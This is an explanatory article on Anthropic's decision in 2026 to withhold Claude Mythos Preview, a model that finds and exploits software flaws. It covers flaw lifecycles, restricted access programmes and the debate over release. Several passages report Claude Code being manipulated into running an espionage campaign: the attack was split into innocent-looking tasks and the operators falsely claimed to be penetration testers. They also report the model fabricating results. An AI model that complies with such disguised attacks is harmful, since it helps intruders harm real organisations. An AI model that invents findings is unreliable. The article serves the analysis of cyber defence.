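# Withholding an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws

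## Software flaws, exploits, patches and the model Anthropic held back

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a general-purpose AI system that reads and writes text and code, made by the American company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and could turn many of them into working attacks. The company did not put the model on sale, but gave it to a selected group of companies and software maintainers so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune magazine that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely within the year.

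Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so a model that helps one group can help the other. Whether withholding the model protects anyone depends on what happens to a flaw from the day a programmer introduces it until the last affected machine receives the patch.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. Public records document most of the history of one vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs firewalls and routers.

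The mistake is about 27 years old. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace it to a feature that OpenBSD's programmers added in 1998 to the code that handles internet connections. From then on, anyone who knew of the mistake and could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it remotely, as often as they liked, though as far as the maintainers were aware, nobody knew of the mistake.

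Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026. Anthropic's researchers ran the model about a thousand times over OpenBSD's code for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer price. At this stage the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Anyone who finds a zero-day can use it, including someone who found it earlier and kept quiet. The owners of the machines can do little about it because they have no patch or warning.

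Anthropic then told OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw privately. In this practice, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the finder informs the maintainer and publishes details only after a set period, usually 90 days. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus another 45. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers while the maintainer writes a patch, and the deadline stops a slow maintainer from leaving users exposed indefinitely. Until a patch is released, the finder and maintainer know how to exploit the flaw, and users remain exposed without knowing it.

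A report normally includes a severity rating, which indicates, on a scale up to "critical", how much an attacker could do with the flaw and how easily. Maintainers use it to decide what to repair first. Mythos Preview rates the flaws it finds. Professional testers whom Anthropic hired reviewed 198 of its reports and chose the same rating in 89 per cent of cases and a rating within one level in 98 per cent. That is close agreement, but the testers were Anthropic's contractors, not the maintainers who have to make the repairs. Ratings also depend on who assigns them. Carlini and colleagues call the OpenBSD flaw the most critical that the model found in that system, while OpenBSD's own list of corrections describes it as a "reliability fix".

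On the day of the announcement, an outside programmer used that list to check part of the story. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found a patch dated 25 March 2026, with a one-line notice that certain malformed network traffic could crash the system. The code around the repair was indeed about 27 years old.

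Once the patch was public, the flaw became an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known and has a patch but remains open on machines that have not installed it. N stands for the number of days since publication. Far more people can use an N-day than a zero-day, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days and describe the patch as a roadmap to the bug. The difficulty of turning a patch into an exploit used to protect people who were slow to update, because it took a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows.

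The patch gap is the time between when a patch is published and when most machines have installed it. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and some may never do so, such as those running old software that no company still supports. Even experts can easily overlook this gap. In a video that Willison quotes, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux and said that the maintainers had deployed patches, so anyone running the software was no longer vulnerable, but that is true only for those who have installed the patches.

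### Why a crash is not yet an attack

The OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. Repeated crashes can keep a company's network or an internet service offline, which security specialists call denial of service, but they don't give the attacker data or control. Attackers place far more value on arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program they like on someone else's machine.

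A program keeps its data and instructions in the computer's memory, and most of the flaws in Anthropic's account let outside input alter parts of memory that it should never reach. Random changes usually crash the program. To take control, an attacker has to make changes precise enough that the program keeps running and does what the attacker wants. Anthropic grades its models on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes. Unlike Anthropic's earlier models, Mythos Preview reached the highest step in some cases.

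Designers of modern systems assume that flaws exist and add defenses that make them harder to exploit. An operating system randomizes where it keeps things in memory, so an intruder who can overwrite memory does not know what is where. A browser runs each web page's code in a sealed compartment. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading or changing a piece of memory, which is of little use alone against a well-defended system. Exploit writers therefore chain flaws together, using one to learn the memory layout and another to make the change the attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained two to four flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. In another case, the researchers worked with the model to build a web page that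 gave an attacker access to the core of the operating system on the computer of anyone who opened it.

Finding a flaw mainly involves reading code and noticing where it does something its programmers didn't intend. Building an exploit is closer to engineering under hostile conditions, with many small steps that all have to work. A person or a model can be good at the first and poor at the second. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was selling to the public in April, found about 500 zero-days in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read), according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Yet in Anthropic's tests it almost always failed to write an exploit unaided. Mythos Preview could do both, and expert testers estimated that it finished in hours exploits that would have taken them weeks.

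The model did not exploit every flaw it found, so the number of flaws does not measure how many break-ins are possible. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's.

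Exploits are useful to defenders too. A maintainer with a pile of reports needs to know which flaws are dangerous, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FreeBSD, another operating system. Anyone reading the code might have dismissed one of its flaws as harmless, assuming that a standard protection would stop an attack. Only the attempt to write an exploit revealed that the usual protections did not apply there. This makes it hard to offer defenders a model that finds flaws but refuses to exploit them, because they would lose their best test of what to repair first.

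### What Anthropic reported on 7 April 2026

A small team at Anthropic had spent several weeks testing Mythos Preview on real software. They put a program and its code on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code, experiment and write a report. A second copy of the model then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. The model found almost all of them without human help after the first request. Even Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning.

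Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic could describe only a handful, because more than 99 per cent still had no patch. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, two of the published cases show how widely the consequences of a flaw can vary.

FFmpeg is a code library for reading and writing video that nearly every major video service relies on. Mythos Preview found that a specially made video file could crash it. The mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only 16 years ago, in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the mistake. Carlini and colleagues rate the flaw below critical and think an attacker would struggle to do more than cause a crash with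 it.

The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and much worse. It let anyone on the internet, without an account or password, take complete control of a server running the system's file-sharing service. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no human involvement after the initial request.

In April, readers largely had to take Anthropic's word about the flaws that were still unpatched. As a partial remedy, the company published cryptographic hashes for some of the flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, and nobody can later match it to a different document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute the string again and confirm that the company had that text in April. Carlini and colleagues point out that, before the release, a hash does not show that the text describes a real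 flaw.

Anthropic did not train the model to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and they note that the same improvements made it better at writing patches. If they are right, a developer cannot easily build a model that programs well but cannot exploit flaws, and competitors should expect their own models to gain this ability once they program well enough. On the day of the announcement, Axios cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would offer it only to a small set of companies, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

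### Project Glasswing and the later versions

Anthropic had no plan for a general release of Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of this class widely eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, it set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Mythos models for defensive work. The launch partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Some partners had been using the model for weeks before the public heard of it.

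Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own products and the open-source code they depended on, and to stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, because volunteers maintain much of the open-source code and would have to deal with the reports of flaws.

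The line between those who have the model and those who do not has moved several times since:

- **26 March 2026.** Drafts of an Anthropic blog post leaked, and the name Claude Mythos became public.
- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and opened Project Glasswing.
- **2 June.** About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined the first 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that the first group had covered thinly. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds, on the authority of the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also gained access.
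- **9 June.** Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions, went to Glasswing members. A US government order took both offline for part of the month.
- **21 August.** Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security.
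- **1 September.** Version 5.1 followed the same pattern, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes: Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted partners.
- **6 October.** Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply.
- **9 November.** Version 5.2 of both models came out.

### Who can use Mythos 5.2 in December 2026

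Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same system, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Anyone can use the system with those safeguards, but Anthropic still withholds its use without them. In April it had withheld the model altogether, so arguments about withholding made in the spring do not always apply in the autumn.

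Mythos 5.2 is open only to vetted defenders of computer systems and vetted life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is cheaper than Mythos Preview, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, compared with $25 and $125.

Security applicants go through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises the company's most capable models at every level, so the levels differ in what the safeguards let through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the conditions:

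| Level | Who may apply | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, operators of critical infrastructure, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Internal and government teams that stage attacks, and security testing firms; no individuals | The same, plus simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has authority to test |
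| Specialized Access | A limited group of organisations, including the existing Glasswing members | Testing of high-risk systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

Anthropic expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for the first level, and aims to answer those applications within days. Red Team applications can take a few weeks, and some blocks remain even after approval, such as those on deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money. Anthropic reviews each applicant for the highest level together with the US government. The American public sector is the latest group to gain access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that verified government security teams have been able to run Mythos 5.2 since 30 November in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive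 government work.

Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, gives business customers more indirect access to the model. A customer chooses some of its own code for the model to scan and receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches. A person must approve the patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. Claude Security's customers cannot instruct the model to write an exploit.

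## The case for withholding the model

Anthropic's argument for holding back Mythos Preview is about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once developers use them to catch flaws before new code ships. They worry about the transition, when the world still runs on old code and a model can find its flaws much faster than people can repair them. The argument has five premises:

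1. The model makes finding and exploiting flaws cheap. This matters only if a shortage of skill and labour was holding attackers back, and if the model gives them much more than they already had. An attacker who gets in with a stolen password has no need of it.
2. A general release equips attackers and defenders on the same day. For withholding to change that, attackers must be unable to steal the model, rent it under a false name or find an equivalent elsewhere. Some have tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attempted more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed at every one.
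3. Attackers need fewer steps than defenders. An attacker needs one working exploit and a machine that is open to it. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch, publish it and persuade everyone to install it. The premise would fail if the model sped up all of that work as much as it speeds up the attack. In May, however, Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the slow part, and finding them the easy part.
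4. No developer has safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that this was true of every company, itself included. Such a premise can expire. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers 18 days later, and since then the premise has supported withholding only the version without them.
5. Comparable models will arrive elsewhere within months, so the aim is to gain time for repair and not to keep the ability secret for good. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within six to twelve months of 22 May. The delay has to be long enough for defenders to repair something important, and they have to use it.

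If all this holds, the developer should give the model first to the people who maintain the most widely used software, and sell it to everyone else once those maintainers have fixed the flaws or safeguards can stop its misuse. The plan depends heavily on how close competitors are to building such a model. Waiting would gain almost nothing if one were a week behind, but if none were likely to succeed for ten years, Anthropic could wait and nobody would need to hurry.

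Attackers could use the model in at least five ways, which the premises don't distinguish. These uses suit different attackers and have different obstacles.

### Finding flaws that nobody knows about

Searching for a zero-day used to take scarce experts a long time. Mythos Preview found several important flaws in the video library FFmpeg over a few hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 altogether.

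The model also finds flaws that automated tools tend to miss. Those tools feed a program random input and wait for a crash, so they miss a login page that lets in the wrong person without crashing. Carlini and colleagues report flaws of this sort that let a stranger log in without a password or become an administrator. Keeping source code secret also offers less protection than it used to, because the model can reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled program that a company ships. The researchers used this method to find flaws that let them take full control of smartphones and knock servers offline remotely.

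States and well-organised groups probably gain most from zero-days, because they pursue specific, well-defended targets and can wait for the right flaw. The strongest states mainly gain a larger number of them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that Russia and China have so far used AI to refine abilities they already had. Smaller groups can gain abilities they lacked. Anthropic describes a team of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Changsha, who set Claude to search network equipment and security products for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The team used models that Anthropic sold to the public, none of them Mythos-class.

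Ordinary criminals have less use for zero-days. According to figures that CSIS cites, 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and many attackers logged in with stolen or leaked credentials. Even so, attackers are using more zero-days. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google counted at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Attackers may be using more because flaws have become easier to find, but the count doesn't show how they found them.

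An attacker also still has to exploit the flaw, which Mythos Preview could not do over a network in Linux.

### Turning a patch into an attack

Attackers often used to need weeks to work backwards from a published patch to an exploit. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. In 2020, the security firm Mandiant reviewed 25 N-days (publicly known flaws with a patch available) and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

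Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much a model shortens that time. These Anthropic researchers used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and 21 for the core of Windows. Firefox's source code is public, but Microsoft ships only compiled programs, so anyone studying a Windows patch first has to translate it back into readable code.

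For each patch, the model received the software before and after the repair, and information an outsider could have had. For Firefox, this was the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating. For Windows, it was Microsoft's short public notice and the output of standard tools for reading compiled code. The model had no internet access, and each model in the test had three attempts at each flaw.

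The researchers graded two stages. First, the model had to crash the unpatched software through the right flaw, which shows that it has identified the mistake and can trigger it on demand. Then it had to build a working exploit. In Firefox, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine should never be able to reach, and fail to read it once the patch was in place. In Windows, it had to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. The best public model in the test was Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers ran with its safeguards off.

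| | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour. Its first Windows crash took 31 minutes, which Axios reported as the time to an exploit. The Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in all, and the eight full exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each.

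Updates reach users more slowly than that. Mozilla adds a fix to its public code before it releases the new version of Firefox, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. An attacker who used Mythos Preview to monitor the public code could have had the first exploit about 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's enrolled machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

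The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's rating of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and for one rated "unlikely" it built an exploit that took over the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrates the rating to human researchers.

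The researchers conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. But in their tests, the Windows exploits cost more than a few thousand dollars, the full set of Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and more than half of the patches yielded no exploit. The tests were also easier than a real attack. The model attacked Firefox's engine outside the sealed compartment that surrounds it in the real browser, and every Windows flaw required the attacker to already have an account on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

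Criminals gain most from this route, because they can make money from almost any machine that is behind on its updates. They have already begun to automate it with other models. On 16 November 2026 Google published evidence of a system called exploit_agent, which its researchers had found on an unsecured server. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the system compared web software before and after each patch, wrote an exploit and launched it without human approval. TechRadar reports that a campaign in August hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, starting four days after the flaws became public. It adds that the attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and list the targets.

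Automation also produces many exploits that do not work. Hundreds of them, most likely written by AI, appeared after one set of patches in October.

The N-day results strengthen the argument for withholding the model, because attackers can learn from every published fix where a flaw used to be. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, attackers could have run it on those patches as they appeared and used the resulting exploits against anyone who had not yet updated.

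### Joining minor flaws into a serious one

Maintainers tend to put off fixing flaws that look minor, which is dangerous if an attacker can chain them. Cheng and colleagues write that in internal testing they were most concerned by the model's ability to build the separate parts of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. They name exploit-building as one of the main reasons for choosing Project Glasswing over a general release.

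In one case Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both compartments that confine a web page in a browser. To see how often it could do something similar, Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each to take full control of the machine, adding other flaws where needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One attack that combined flaws took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published descriptions of attacks, so the success rate on old flaws may somewhat overstate its ability.

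Some defences block an attack unless the attacker finds another flaw. Others make an attack so tedious that most people give up. Carlini and colleagues expect the second kind to weaken considerably, since anyone can run many copies of a model through the tedious steps at once.

States have the most to gain from exploit chains, because the people they spy on often use hardened phones, browsers and servers. A criminal gang that picks badly defended networks usually doesn't need one. But a chain fails if any step fails, and CSIS argues that each step gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker. It recommends dividing networks into separate parts and giving each account as few permissions as possible, so that one break-in doesn't give the attacker access to everything.

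### Running a long intrusion with little supervision

An exploit gives an intruder access to one machine. To steal anything valuable, the intruder usually has to explore the network, collect passwords, move to other machines and copy the data out before anyone notices. This used to take a team of people days or weeks.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to do most of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

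The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote an exploit and stopped for human approval. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. After approval, Claude gathered passwords, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

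Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign shows that misuse already happens. A state used a commercial model against real targets and got past its safeguards for long enough to break into some of them. The campaign is weaker evidence about what Mythos Preview would add, because the operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and most of the targets appear to have kept them out. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity* that AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A Mythos-class model might have supplied new exploits against the organisations that had avoided those mistakes, but nobody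 has seen that happen.

Sources disagree about how common such operations are. After the announcement of Mythos, CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It considered the breach of nine Mexican government agencies more typical, in which one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to move very fast but directed every stage. That judgement already looks out of date. Anthropic has since reported that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of one provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it until they no longer did.

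Criminal and spy groups with many possible targets and few skilled operators benefit most from handing this work to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the attack frameworks now in use give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces for defenders to find. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier, and expects sophisticated attacks with no human direction within three to six months.

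### Attackers without specialist skill

If anyone could use the model to obtain exploits overnight, as Anthropic engineers without security training did, more people could mount a serious attack, and defenders could no longer assume that a sophisticated attack comes from a state.

Something like this is already happening with weaker models. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic reports that the activist took over at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and copied about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so the attacker did not have to pay for the model. Based on 832 accounts it banned between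 March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI agents rather than in technical skill.

CSIS is more sceptical about novices. It notes that criminals can subscribe to a malicious code generator for as little as $300, but that the code often contains serious errors that unskilled buyers can't recognise. It follows the security firm CrowdStrike in expecting mid-level attackers to gain most, such as the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations, or North Korea's hackers. These groups know enough to check a model's work but have lacked the staff to operate on a large scale.

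A stronger model would remove part of the novice's difficulty. An exploit is easy to check because it either gives access to the machine or it doesn't, and Mythos Preview can test its own attempts until one works. The rest of an intrusion has no such simple test. A novice who receives a confident summary of a stolen database may not know that half of it is invented. The best guess is therefore that the middle tier would gain most from a general release, and novices clearly less.

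### How large the harm could be

The harm from an exploit depends on how many machines run the flawed software, how many of them are still unpatched when the exploit appears, and how much an attacker can do with each. All three can be very large.

Much of the world shares the same code, so one flaw can expose many users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank site look legitimate. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. A break-in at a shared service can also harm many customers. Anthropic found that one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers.

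Many of the machines that matter most are slow to update. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Some can be offline only during fixed maintenance periods, some have operators who have promised continuous service, and others depend on a manufacturer to supply the update. Many of these systems were not worth attacking when an exploit took an expert weeks to write, but more of them are at $2,000 or less per exploit.

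Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. If a general release of the model raised that cost by 10% for one year, the increase would be $50 billion. The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what the real increase would be.

So far, people have observed espionage with a handful of confirmed break-ins, data theft from large companies, and a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through one printer program, but no catastrophe. Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable models by August 2026. That counts in favour of the restrictions, but it also means there is no record of what attackers do with such a model.

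Anthropic's warning of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security is therefore an inference. For those consequences to follow, exploits that work on a test machine would have to work on many different live systems, attackers would have to want destruction more than money or secrets, and many organisations would have to fail to contain the damage at about the same time. Each of these is possible, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world through unpatched machines. But none of the tests of Mythos Preview measures how likely all three are to happen together.

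CSIS warns policymakers against basing policy on speculative worst cases, and thinks the real danger is that familiar attacks are becoming faster and cheaper. Even without a catastrophe, withholding the model would be justified if the additional thefts, ransom demands and shutdowns that would follow a general release outweighed what everyone without access loses by waiting.

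## The case for releasing it

Critics dispute both sides of that comparison. Some think a general release would have given attackers little they did not already have, while others think Anthropic underrates what defenders lose by waiting. These objections rest on different premises, and someone who accepts one may have good reason to reject another.

### The charge of hype

Within a week of the announcement, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points without questioning them. He added in a video interview, The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that Anthropic was convincing people of a "step change in capability" when the evidence so far suggested there might not have been one. Yann LeCun,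 formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (quoted in Ziyauddin, 2026). The podcast All-In (2026), which President Trump's adviser David Sacks co-hosts, billed its discussion of the decision as "serious or marketing stunt?"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objects that Anthropic turned off "sandboxing", the sealed compartment around a program, when it tested the model. He also thinks that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, adds that the ability was not new. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per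 cent of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, and Claude Opus 4.6 had found its 500 zero-days before Anthropic announced Mythos. On a well-known benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, which Newport sees as solid incremental progress.

These critics have less independent evidence than it appears, because Schneier, LeCun and Newport all rely on the same test. The security company AISLE ran it and reported that cheaper public models could repeat much of Anthropic's analysis. As a reader pointed out beneath the article, Newport counts the test twice, because he also cites the head of another company who was quoting its result.

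The benchmark can also support the opposite conclusion. Opus 4.6 failed about a third of the tasks, and the newer Mythos Preview failed about half as many. But the benchmark measures how reliably a model can reproduce known flaws, which Opus already did fairly well. The two models differed far more in writing exploits. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that in a test on Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Marcus is right that a real browser has further defences, but that does not explain the difference between the two models.

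Schneier agrees with Anthropic about more than the phrase "PR play" suggests. In the same post, he writes that the new models build effective exploits without human help, and that everyone panicking about the consequences is right about the problem, even if they're wrong about the timing. He thinks defenders have an advantage for now, because it is easier for an AI to find a flaw so it can be fixed than to find and exploit it, but expects that advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public.

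A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) thinks Anthropic has a record of apocalyptic and somewhat questionable statements, but he observed that security people found this one much more credible. Some had seen AI-written reports of flaws improve. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most important Linux developers, said these reports had been mostly junk until, within about a month, "the world switched".

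By the autumn, few specialists doubted that AI had transformed the search for software flaws. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* cites research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that AI had helped double the number of flaws discovered in a year. The specialists Reuters interviewed agreed that defenders now had less time, but disagreed about whether a wave of attacks would follow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, argued that AI mostly finds exotic bugs that attackers would struggle to use.

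Within one week in November, Microsoft had an outage, flights were grounded and banking services failed. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth, who wrote that attackers can now find and exploit flaws far faster than software makers can fix them. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found only one recent outage that officials had publicly tied to AI. It hit the National Security Agency's internal network while the agency was installing patches for a flaw that researchers had found with AI's help. People are now finding flaws in large numbers, but it is still unclear whether attacks have surged too, and none of these counts separates Mythos from other models.

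### The comparison with GPT-2

When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, critics took it as an admission that the company's warnings had been marketing. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed up the company's method as "scare, hype, release" and traced it back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of that decision and later helped to found Anthropic. The analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, also sympathised with the cynics who see such warnings as marketing.

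OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write convincing fake news, so in February 2019 it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

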